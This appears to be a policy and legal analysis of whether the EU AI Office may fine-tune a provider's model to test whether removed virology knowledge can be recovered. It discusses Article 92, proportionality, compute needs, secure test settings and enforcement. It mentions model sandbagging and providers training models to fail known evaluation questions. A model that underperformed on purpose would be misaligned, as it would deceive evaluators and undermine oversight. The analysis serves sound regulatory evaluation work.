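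AFTUNE can also check the model's replies against the hash of the trained weights. This is useful for a recovery test because the hash would no longer match if the provider added a stored unlearning change after training. AFTUNE made training the Llama model 18% to 36% slower, which would be acceptable for an official test. But the largest model with reported overhead has 14 billion weights, and the method depends on the secure hardware being sound. The provider must also publish the hash of its starting model in advance.

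A zero-knowledge proof would avoid relying on hardware. It is mathematical evidence that a calculation was done correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers in the calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a declared training procedure and dataset. The system is designed for small add-ons and starts from a public model, so it doesn't yet fit a full recovery test on a secret model. Jin and colleagues note that such proofs can add up to 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights takes to produce a single token.

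### When a service would be enough

The AI Office could reasonably try a service before asking for the weights, because a clear recovery would make deeper access unnecessary.

A pass would count only if the service let the Office choose the training data, search a wide range of learning rates and train all the weights. The service would also have to accept the pre-removal version, and return each model without re-applying the unlearning or blocking the result. Fine-tuning with the same settings would have to recover the hidden birthdays. The Office would also need good evidence, ideally from secure hardware, that it had tested the deployed model. No commercial service described here meets all of these conditions, but a provider could build one that does from tools its own staff probably already use.

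The Office could not run the white-box attacks through such a service, though so far this loss may be modest. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, training the most resistant model to imitate the original model's internal activity recovered hardly more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. Defences like SpecDef, which make training break down, are a bigger problem. Through a service, the Office would see only that its runs failed. To find out why, it would have to inspect the weights or work with them on the provider's premises.

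If testers can't recover the virology knowledge through a good fine-tuning service, that is decent evidence that customers can't either. But if the provider intends to publish the weights, attackers will be able to use every white-box method, so the Office should test the model with the same access before publication.

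## Does the law allow the Commission to fine-tune a model whose weights are secret?

If a provider refuses to run a fine-tuning service for the AI Office, or the Office needs to work with the weights directly, it matters whether Article 92 entitles the Commission to retrain a model that nobody outside the company has been able to change. The law doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the powers are too new for settled case law, so any answer is an interpretation. The most convincing reading is probably that the Commission may fine-tune a copy of the model when it has a good reason to ask what the weights contain. It will sometimes lack such a reason if the weights stay secret.

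### The argument for the Commission

The European Commission's regulation allows officials to access the model's weights, do whatever the provider's employees can do with the model, and obtain everything else the evaluation needs. An official with this access could fine-tune the model, so the dispute is about whether the law permits it.

Article 92 arguably doesn't need to mention fine-tuning to allow it. Article 92(1) gives the AI Office the power to "conduct evaluations", and Article 92(3) covers the access that an evaluation needs. Neither paragraph names a method, not even prompts or multiple-choice tests, which nobody doubts the Office may use. On this view, fine-tuning is something an evaluator does after getting access, and it needs no separate permission.

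That argument works only if fine-tuning counts as evaluation, and the EU's Code of Practice suggests that it does. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the appendix's example methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and tools. If the Code treats fine-tuning as a normal part of a provider's own evaluations, it would be odd for the word "evaluations" in Article 92 to exclude it.

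In its response to the draft regulation, BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also warned that access to weights includes "the ability to fine-tune and repurpose models". It asked the Commission to take weights off the list, but the Commission left them on. A consultation response can't settle what a law means, though this one makes it harder for a provider to claim that reading "access" to include fine-tuning is far-fetched.

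EU competition law offers a rough precedent. In Nexans v Commission (2020), officials had copied data from company computers during an inspection and examined it later in Brussels. The rules on inspections did not expressly provide for this, but the Court of Justice accepted it, treating the copying as a step in the examination that the rules did authorise. The Commission could similarly argue that fine-tuning is a step in evaluating a model. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning changes the copied model, whereas a copied document stays as it was.

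### The argument for the provider

BSA also stated the opposite view, that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". It objected to the word "modify" in the draft because officials might use it to change how a live model behaves. The final text allows changes to the system state during interaction but only "access" to the weights. A provider could argue that the drafters knew how to permit changes and chose not to do so for the weights.

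A recovery test avoids much of this objection because it changes only a copy, which the tester can delete afterwards, while the public goes on using the original. The wording may also differ because the drafters thought that altering a running system needed express permission, since it can affect the people who use it. Training a copied file affects nobody's service. But this is a guess about the drafters' reasons, and a court could still read the difference to mean that fine-tuning is not permitted.

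The provider's other main argument is that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements. CCIA Europe made this point about a different provision, on emergency orders that could keep a model off the market, but it also applies to model access. Article 92(6) requires the Commission only to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". If Article 92(3) does not itself cover access to weights, or changing them, the list in the implementing regulation cannot add those powers.

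The case depends on the Act's words "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could argue that APIs and source code only let someone use or read a model, and that the general words cover only similar kinds of access, which would exclude fine-tuning. The Commission could answer that source code is among a software company's most closely guarded assets, so the legislators evidently expected access to go far beyond what customers get. It could add that Article 92(1) tasks the AI Office with investigating systemic risks, and that the Office could not properly investigate a risk that lies in the weights if it were limited to APIs and code. EU courts generally prefer a reading that lets a provision achieve its purpose, which favours the Commission.

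Even the provider's narrow reading would allow some form of recovery test. Article 92(3) names APIs without limiting them to questions and answers, and companies usually offer fine-tuning through APIs. A provider that already lets customers fine-tune its model could hardly argue that the same service becomes an unlawful intervention when the AI Office uses it. The narrow reading would mainly exclude white-box methods, such as training with a custom loss function.

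The Commission can also reduce the uncertainty by stating, in its decision requesting access, that the evaluators will train copies of the model, for what purpose and within what limits. If it asked only for "weights", it would risk a dispute over whether the Office could train the model after the Office already had the file.

A provider that disagreed would probably have to go to court. PPC Land reported a complaint from AI & Partners, the Dutch business association, that the draft offered no way to contest the terms of access before complying with them. The final text does not add one. If a provider challenges a decision at the Court of Justice, the time limit for imposing fines is paused until the case ends, so the provider could not escape a fine just by prolonging the case.

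### What the consultation changed

The three submissions of April 2026 differed on how deep the Commission's access should go. CCIA Europe read Article 92(3) as setting an order of preference, with APIs first and "further" means only when needed, and worried that those further means could expose trade secrets. BSA argued on security grounds that regulators expect companies to keep tight control over their weights, and that a demand from the Commission would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or hostile aims.

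Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argued for deeper access by citing the experience of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had said that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also wrote that the AI Office needs versions of a model from before and after the safety measures, because tests of the earlier version show what the model can do and tests of the later one show how much risk remains.

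| Request | Made by | Result in the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer APIs to other means of access | CCIA Europe | Not adopted |
| Allow model access only as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Not adopted |
| Write the strict-necessity rule of Article 78(2) into the article on access | CCIA Europe | Not adopted there, though another article applies the rule to outside experts |
| Remove weights from the list | BSA | Not adopted |
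| Replace "modify" with "inspect" | BSA | Not adopted, but the item now covers only the state "during interaction" |
| Limit access to what is necessary and proportionate | BSA | Partly adopted: access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Require a structured dialogue before any request | BSA | Not adopted, so the dialogue remains optional |
| Keep access to weights | Uuk | Adopted |
| State that access covers versions with and without safety measures | Uuk | Not adopted |

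The industry groups lost most of the argument over wording, but Article 78(2) still protects them. It limits authorities to "strictly necessary" data, and because it is in the Act itself, it binds the Commission whether or not the implementing regulation repeats it. It also requires authorities to protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*.

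Nobody knows exactly how demanding "strictly necessary" is. A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that the Act does not define the phrase and argues that it sets regulators a disproportionately high threshold. On a strict reading, the Commission could not demand weights if an API test would answer its question, so the rule could have nearly the same effect as the last-resort clause that CCIA Europe wanted.

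An API test usually can't verify a claim about a model's weights. To show why it needs to fine-tune the model, the Commission could cite Che and colleagues, whose tampering attacks recovered far more knowledge than their prompts did.

The Commission would find it harder to show that it needs its own copy of the weights. BSA argued that the AI Office could do its work through controlled APIs, joint testing or "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". Such an environment could allow full fine-tuning on hardware the provider controls, so BSA's proposal is a better argument against moving the weights to Brussels than against fine-tuning them. If the test would be equally reliable on the provider's premises, strict necessity may well require the Commission to run it there.

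### Which versions the Commission can demand

Article 92(3) gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but a recovery test needs the version from before the knowledge was removed as well as the version on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), both versions count as the same model. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the main training run that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, and different stages of development "are not considered to constitute different models".

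Suppose a provider finishes pre-training a model in January, uses unlearning to remove dual-use virology knowledge in May and releases the model in June. Under the guidelines, the January and June versions are one model, so a request for access could cover both. By the same reasoning, it could also cover a helpful-only version that the provider has made from the model for its own tests. This would provide much of what Uuk asked for, although the implementing regulation doesn't mention versions.

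The provider could still object on two grounds. First, the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and in them the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Second, the provider could argue that the January version falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

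Neither reply is very strong. If January's version and June's are the same model, that model is on the market, and the exception no longer applies to it. The broad definition also saves providers from documenting every intermediate version separately, and a provider that has relied on it for this purpose would struggle to reject it when the Commission asks for access. However, the Commission wrote this part of the guidelines to explain providers' duties, and a court could read "model" more narrowly when deciding what a company must hand over.

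A model trained on filtered data, however, has no pre-removal version. The closest equivalent is a model trained on the same data without the filter, like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained for comparison. That requires a separate pre-training run, so under the guidelines it would be a different model. If the provider trained it only for research and never released it, the exception probably excludes it from Article 92. The AI Office would then have to rely on the provider's cooperation or on a public model.

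A reference model from another company is not the model concerned either. The Office could evaluate it separately under Article 92, but it would need a reason to investigate that model itself, and wanting a comparison for someone else's model is unlikely to be enough.

Article 91 can fill part of the gap. Besides asking how the provider carried out the unlearning, the Commission could request:

- scores from the pre-removal version, question by question
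- results from any unfiltered comparison model
- the list of documents that the filter discarded
- the logs and settings of any recovery test that the provider has already run

Test results are weaker evidence than the models themselves, because the AI Office can't repeat a test with only the scores. But scores for each question would let the Office check that its own test covers knowledge the model once had.

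The Commission might also be able to request the weights of an old version as "information" under Article 91, since weights are numbers in a file. But if Article 91 already covered weights, there would have been little reason to give the Commission a separate power over model access in Article 92, with its own conditions. Article 91 is also tied to compliance, so it fits less well when the Office is investigating a systemic risk without alleging a breach. It is also doubtful that a request for information could oblige a provider to run a new experiment, although a provider may willingly offer one to avoid a demand for its weights.

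### Why fine-tuning can matter when the weights stay secret

A provider that keeps its weights secret could object that, if the public can't fine-tune the model, recovering the removed virology knowledge by fine-tuning may be little evidence of danger to the public. The Commission would need to explain why the result matters, and could do so in several ways.

One is theft. BSA describes the weights of the most advanced models as high-value targets for states and organised crime, and cites a 2024 RAND report that lists 38 ways of attacking them. BSA used this to argue against giving regulators the weights, but it is also a reason to ask what a thief could do with them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises Commitment 6 of the Code, which requires signatories to protect their models against theft throughout the lifecycle. The Act defines risk as a combination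 of the probability of harm and its severity. Security measures make theft less probable, and a recovery test shows how severe the consequences could be.

Fine-tuning is much more directly relevant when the provider sells it as a product, because customers can then change the model's behaviour without stealing the weights. They can train the model only through the service, subject to its screening and training limits, so testing the service is the best guide to what they could achieve.

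A provider may also publish the weights later. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an example in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) in which a provider starts with API access for registered users and opens access further if monitoring goes well. Under the Code, signatories should also assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate, taking account of how they expect to make their models available over the next 12 months. If a provider plans to publish the weights in the spring, an evaluation the previous autumn should already assume that the public will be able to fine-tune the model.

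Fine-tuning can also give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover. On its own, this is the weakest reason for the Commission to demand fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning often recovers far more than any known prompt does. If fine-tuning recovered the removed knowledge, that would show only that the product might be vulnerable.

The AI Office has the strongest reason to fine-tune a model when the provider relies on the hazardous knowledge being absent from the weights. A company might tell the Office that it needs no filter for virology questions, or that weaker protection against theft is acceptable, because its model no longer contains the knowledge. The Office would then be checking a claim that the provider chose to make and that supports the rest of its safety argument. The provider could withdraw the claim and rely on filters and refusals instead, and the Office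 should then test those.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model doesn't exempt its provider from the systemic-risk rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, safety measures are not a suitable ground for taking a model out of the systemic-risk category. The model "still poses systemic risks", although the provider can count the measures towards its duty to reduce them. The AI Office would therefore keep its power to investigate systemic risk in a model even if the provider had removed every dangerous topic from it.

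### What the Code expects of closed models

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety measures to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider releases and distributes the model. The standard therefore varies between models. A safeguard that fine-tuning can undo might be acceptable for a model on secure servers but unacceptable for one that anyone can download.

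Appendix 3.2, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, also requires elicitation during testing to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects the model to be used. That plainly includes fine-tuning when the weights are published, but when they are secret it does so only if a plausible attacker could obtain them or use a fine-tuning service. A provider could cite this to argue against the Commission that a test more powerful than any realistic attack is not appropriate to the objectives of an evaluation.

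Other passages in the European Commission's Code favour deeper testing. The Code says that providers will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. An input-only test can't conclusively rule out hidden knowledge, as the results on unlearned models show. The Code also stresses the need to keep assessing whether safety measures work. It mentions reducing biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, which is what selective unlearning tries to do.

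The Code is a limited guide to Article 92 because it is voluntary, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it governs what providers do rather than what the Commission may demand. BSA relied on the Code too heavily when it argued that the Commission should not ask for more than the API access, on-site testing or secure hardware that the Code lets providers offer outside evaluators. The measure BSA cited, 3.5, covers monitoring a model after release. A provider's voluntary arrangements with outside researchers don't determine what a public authority needs when it suspects that the provider is wrong.

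### Proportionality in two cases

Under EU law, a measure is normally proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive for what it achieves. Whether a demand for fine-tuning would meet this test depends heavily on the provider's business and on exactly what the provider has claimed.

A provider might offer its model through a chat product and an ordinary API, with no fine-tuning service and no plan to publish the weights, and tell the AI Office that users can't get dual-use virology out of the product. The Office can test that claim by prompting the model, both with the filters on and in a version without filters or refusals. Prompting is less intrusive than fine-tuning and tests the claim more directly. The Commission could argue that fine-tuning is also needed because the weights might be stolen or users might find prompts that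 the tests missed, but those concerns apply to every closed model. If they were always enough, the "strictly necessary" requirement would hardly restrict the Commission.

The Commission would need a reason specific to this model. That could be a recent security breach, or a qualified alert from the scientific panel describing a credible way for attackers to obtain the weights. It could also be a test result. If the model did worse on virology questions than a model that had never learned the subject, that would suggest its knowledge had been suppressed, and would cast doubt on a provider's claim to have filtered the subject out of the training data.

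If the same provider claims that the weights no longer contain the knowledge and relies on this in its safety argument, fine-tuning a copy would probably become proportionate, even though the public can't do it. Prompting can't confirm such a claim, so no less intrusive test of the model would be enough. The Commission should still accept training on the provider's own servers if its evaluators can control the training and verify what happened.

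If a provider sells fine-tuning, the AI Office could easily justify a test through that service without arguing that the weights might be stolen, because customers already use the model this way. The test would also place little burden on the provider, since the service already exists and the weights stay where they are. The Office should run the test with the normal screening of training data switched on, to learn what customers can do, and again with it switched off, to learn how much the model's safety depends on the screening.

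The Commission may have a weaker case for demanding the weights from this provider, which offers a fine-tuning service, than from one that doesn't. The service gives the Commission a less intrusive way to run much of the test, and customers can't use white-box methods either. The Commission could justify going further if the service blocked the necessary training, if the runs kept failing for no clear reason, or if the provider also claimed that the weights no longer contained the hazardous knowledge. If a provider has no such service, the Commission will find it harder to show that fine-tuning is relevant, but once it has shown this, it can fine-tune the model only through the company's internal tools or with the weights themselves.

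Providers can also change category. Once OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service, the Commission could no longer justify fine-tuning a new OpenAI model by what customers do with that service. It would need another reason, such as a claim by OpenAI about what the weights contain.

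## How could the AI Office carry out the test in practice?

If the Commission has a sound legal case for fine-tuning a provider's model to check the claim about virology, the AI Office still needs computers that can train the model and people who know how to do it. It must also avoid creating a new opportunity for someone to steal the weights. How hard this is depends largely on the model's size.

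### Computing power and memory

Engineers often estimate the arithmetic that training takes with the rule

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the individual weights. In their long fine-tuning attacks, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens. One such run needs about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

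and took 17 hours on two H200 chips.

The most capable commercial models are much larger, but their providers rarely publish the size, so the next figures are based on an assumed one. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters in total and uses 100 billion of them for each token, a design that reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Only those 100 billion count in the rule, so training on the same 305 million tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One fine-tuning run would take less than 0.002% of that.

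A full test would take 45 runs, with each of three models run three times at each of five learning rates. If all three models were this large, the test would need about 8 × 10^21 operations, which is under 0.1% of the threshold.

Memory is the harder limit. Full fine-tuning commonly uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the latest calculation of how to adjust it, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. All the parameters count here, because each token may use different ones. One trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes, which would fill 114 H200 chips, assuming 141 gigabytes of memory per chip. Intermediate results need additional memory, so 128 chips (16 machines with eight chips each) is a more realistic minimum. The model that O'Brien and colleagues attacked needs about 0.11 terabytes, which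 fits on one chip.

At the speed per chip that O'Brien and colleagues achieved, 128 chips would finish one run on the assumed model in about four hours and all 45 runs in just over a week. Large clusters usually lose some speed because the chips have to exchange data, and some runs will fail, so a safer guess is that the AI Office would need the cluster for two or three weeks.

The AI Office could start with a smaller cluster. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. The fixed weights need 2 bytes each, so the assumed model would fit on about 15 chips. If this training restored the model's virology knowledge, the Office wouldn't need the larger cluster.

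The implementing regulation doesn't specify whose computers the Office should use. The EU's public supercomputers have enough chips, but many research groups share them, so they are a poor place to put a company's secret model weights.

### Four places to run the test

The Commission could have the weights copied to its own facility. Its evaluators could then use any method, including white-box attacks, and could find out why a run had broken down. They would also know that nobody had reapplied the unlearning after fine-tuning. The provider wouldn't see any of the runs, so it couldn't treat the real runs differently from the controls.

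However, the facility would give thieves a second place to attack. Besides the product, it would hold the pre-removal version and the retrained copies, which are more dangerous. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked for a strong cybersecurity provision covering both the Commission and its experts. The final regulation puts security duties on the experts but sets no specific standard for the Commission's own facilities, which are subject only to the general requirement of adequate cybersecurity in Article 78(2) of the Act.

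Article 14 of the European Commission's regulation generally requires documents and "any other information" to be sent digitally, and allows hand delivery of documents only in exceptional circumstances. If this requirement covers model weights, the provider may have to send them over a network even when sending an encrypted disk by courier would be safer.

If the evaluators work on the provider's premises instead, the weights stay there. The evaluators bring their own training program and test data and use machines the provider has set aside. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use for such visits, including staff screening, escorts, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Article 92 does not give the Office the power to enter buildings, so it would need the provider's cooperation, but a provider that wants to keep its weights on its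 own premises has a good reason to agree. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

Remote work uses the same machines, but the evaluators log in from Brussels. Unlike customers of a fine-tuning service, they write and run the training program themselves. The main danger is that someone steals the weights by using a stolen login or by hiding code in the training program to send them out. Limiting outgoing data greatly reduces this risk. At 2 bytes per parameter, the assumed model's weights fill 2 terabytes, which would take about 185 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabit per second. That connection is still fast enough for test scores and written answers. A thief could compress the weights, but copying them would probably still take weeks, and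 the provider could cut the connection when the test ended.

A secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment) could prevent the provider from reading the test questions and the evaluators from copying the weights. But Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably have to become more efficient at large calculations before companies can rely on them at scale, and that all parties still have to be online at the same time. Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model inside enclaves would itself require substantial research.

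| Arrangement | What evaluators can do | Main risk to the weights | Main risk to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at a Commission facility | Use every method | Thieves have a second place to attack | The model may run badly on unfamiliar machines |
| Work on the provider's premises | Use every method, if they can run their own program | A visitor copies the files | The provider can watch, and it controls the machines |
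| Remote work on the provider's machines | Use every method, if they can run their own program | Someone steals a login or hides code that leaks the weights | The provider can watch, and evaluators can't inspect the machines in person |
| Secure enclave | Score the model; training very large models is unproven | A flaw in the hardware | Evaluators have little room to investigate failed runs |

When the weights are secret, the best choice is probably to run the test on the provider's machines, with evaluators on site while they set up and check the equipment and working remotely afterwards. This also fits the strict necessity rule better than moving the weights would. When the provider has published the weights, the Office can download them and use its own or rented machines, because a theft would give attackers nothing new. Any unpublished version from before the knowledge was removed should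 still stay with the provider.

### Hazardous test data and retrained copies

The Office can run much of the test with text that is safe to send anywhere. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo some unlearning methods, and the WMDP-Bio questions are public. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks are more sensitive, and the group that collected them requires researchers to apply for access. The Office should use such material only if fine-tuning on harmless text recovers none of the removed knowledge, and should use hazardous text only if it has a specific reason.

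If the evaluators run the test on the provider's machines, the provider may be able to read whatever they bring. A provider that learned the test questions could train its next model to fail them. The evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions in Brussels until they score the model, and by using a new set each time. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator's fine-tuning data and methods could help attackers if they leaked. Access can be restricted to limit leaks, because the people who write the hazardous questions don't need the weights and the engineers who train the model don't need to see every question.

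A successful recovery test produces a dangerous model that has regained its virology knowledge and may have lost its refusals. If the evaluators saved the results of all 45 runs, they would have about 90 terabytes of such models at the assumed model size. It would be better to score each copy as soon as its run ends and then destroy it. If the evaluators encrypt each copy with its own key from the start, destroying the key also makes any forgotten backup unreadable.

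The regulation requires outside experts, as well as officials, to delete data that is no longer needed. CCIA Europe wanted a separate, strict duty to delete everything when an expert's contract ends, but the final text doesn't include one. The Commission could add that duty to the contract.

Destroying the copies too early could make the findings harder to check if the provider disputes them, as it has a right to do. The evaluators should keep everything needed to repeat a run, except the starting weights, which the provider still has: the training text, the settings, the order of the examples, a hash of the starting weights, and the model's answers. The provider can then repeat the run itself. If it contests a result, the two sides could keep the copy that produced it encrypted on the provider's machines, with the key split between them so that neither can decrypt it alone.

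### Should the provider switch off its logs?

A provider's computers normally log who connects, which files they open and what they do. Article 2(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order the provider to disable logs of the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. PPC Land (2026) reported that the March draft would have let the Commission order the provider to "disable and remove" them.

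Uuk supported this power because a provider that could monitor the Commission's tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. In a recovery test, the provider could identify the control runs and interfere only with the real ones.

CCIA Europe objected that the order could conflict with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against cyberattacks. Logs are one of the main ways to notice that someone is copying the weights. Other authorities, such as data protection and financial regulators, may also require logs. CCIA Europe proposed keeping the logs and protecting the test with confidentiality commitments and a controlled environment.

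Both concerns are reasonable, but they mostly involve different records. To detect theft, the provider needs to know who logged in, when, and how much data left the machines. It could interfere with the test only if it had the training text, questions and answers. The Commission could order the provider to stop recording that material but keep logging access and data transfers, and the words "to the extent necessary" arguably require the Commission to make a distinction of this kind.

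For records that serve both purposes, the machines could write to an encrypted store that the provider can open only after the test, or earlier if both sides agree there is an emergency. The Commission also has an interest in keeping logs, because without logs it would struggle to show that its evaluators were not the source if the weights leaked a month after the evaluation.

### Who would do the work

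The Commission normally finds independent experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest under Article 4 of the regulation. It can build a standing list from the replies and choose from it later without a new procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. CCIA Europe opposed appointing panel members directly, because the panel also warns the AI Office about risky models and its members might not be impartial when they test one.

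A standing list of experts would be very useful for recovery tests, which require engineers who have trained models across a hundred or more chips, biologists who can write questions whose answers are hard to guess, and someone responsible for security. Finding all of them after a worrying result could take months.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which look back three years at employment in the industry, and those of the European Food Safety Authority, which cover about five years of interests. The final text adds a declaration of interests, which Uuk had pointed out was missing from the draft, and lets the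 Commission end an expert's appointment if serious doubts arise about their independence. It does not ban experts from taking a job with a provider afterwards, although Uuk had proposed a 12-month ban.

Many of the people who can do this work are employed by AI companies or test models for them under contract. Uuk suggested letting experts come directly from industry until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that. The regulation allows this, because the Commission must consider past contracts but need not exclude everyone who has had one. It would be sensible to be stricter about contracts with the company under evaluation than about those with its competitors, though an expert who knows several companies' secrets is also a risk.

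Providers can submit reasoned observations against an expert, which the draft did not provide for. The Commission can end an appointment on that basis only with proof that "manifestly and unequivocally" shows the expert fails the criteria, so a provider can't easily delay a test this way. The Commission must also assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment, and the expert must maintain them throughout.

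The AI Office has been developing a scoring system for the outside evaluators that providers hire. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system doesn't apply to the Commission's own experts, but the Office could use the same criteria in its call.

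### How long it would take

The Code of Practice's period of 20 business days for most external evaluations is a useful guide, though it doesn't bind the Commission. Charnock and colleagues associate white-box access with evaluations longer than 20 business days, and report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests.

On the assumptions above, the 45 runs alone would take two or three weeks. Before that, the evaluators have to get training to work properly on the machines, confirm that the model is the deployed version, and show that their method can recover facts deliberately hidden in it. Afterwards, they will probably want to follow up surprising results. Six to ten weeks from first access to a finding seems realistic, though it could take longer if training keeps breaking down.

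Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and for an explicit right to extend them. The regulation includes neither, so the Commission should state in its access decision how long access must last and when the Commission may ask for more time. A provider can ask for more time to grant access if it gives reasons before the deadline.

The AI Office must also consult the Board before an evaluation. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Unless the Office can consult it between meetings, an evaluation planned in December might have to wait until spring.

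The AI Office must also decide when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that choices such as when to end testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation shape a model's safety profile, yet providers don't have to disclose them as choices. The Office's own tests involve the same choices, so if it stops after 45 runs without recovering any of the removed knowledge, it should be able to show that it set this limit beforehand and explain why it chose it.

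### If the provider refuses or obstructs the test

Refusing access can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Article 101 covers refused model access as well as false or misleading answers to requests for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

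Partial access is harder to punish. A provider might supply the weights without a program that can train them, or cap the learning rate far below the useful range. The Commission could cite the regulation's ban on such constraints and argue that access too limited for an evaluation is not the access it requested. It would have a much stronger case if its decision specified the learning rates, number of steps and speed it needed, because a provider could claim to have complied with a vague decision.

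A fine also takes time, because the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The provider gains little by stalling until the deadline for fines has passed. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for access restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

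Daily penalties would put more pressure on a provider that keeps delaying. Uuk observed that both the Act and the draft mention periodic penalty payments without saying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits but doesn't specify either point, so the Commission would have a weak legal basis for charging a provider for each day without access.

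Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen adds that a structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that doesn't want anyone to fine-tune its model might give up its removal claim and commit to stronger filters and better protection against theft. That could be a good outcome if the weights are secret, but it wouldn't make a model the public can download any safer.

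However, refusal could weaken the Commission's position under Article 93, because the Commission can require measures against systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A blocked recovery test provides no evidence of whether the knowledge can be recovered. The Office should therefore run the API tests first, so that it has some results if the provider then refuses to go further.

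In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs both a first indication that the provider has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A provider's refusal to give access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still need evidence of the risk, such as detailed virology answers it had already obtained through an API.

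CCIA Europe argued that this power exceeds the Act, which it reads as allowing such measures only against AI systems. It also argued that a provider should at least have a right to be heard first. Uuk strongly supported the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the many products built on it. He wanted the text to confirm that the power covers models already on the market, and to allow interim measures after proceedings have begun. The Commission adopted neither side's changes.

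The objection is serious because the regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which concern arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. An order that stops sales goes well beyond a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order only uses an existing power earlier. A court might not accept that, so Article 93 is the safer basis when there is time to use it.

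### How the Commission has used its powers so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no decision requesting access to a model under Article 92. Its public steps had been requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, they went to more than 30 providers, most of them not already in informal contact with the Office.

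Uuk's newsletter reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and security. None of the reported questions were about knowledge removed from a model. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

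The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing leading models. Cornelißen reports that it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nothing in Cornelißen's report suggests that the agency could fine-tune either model.

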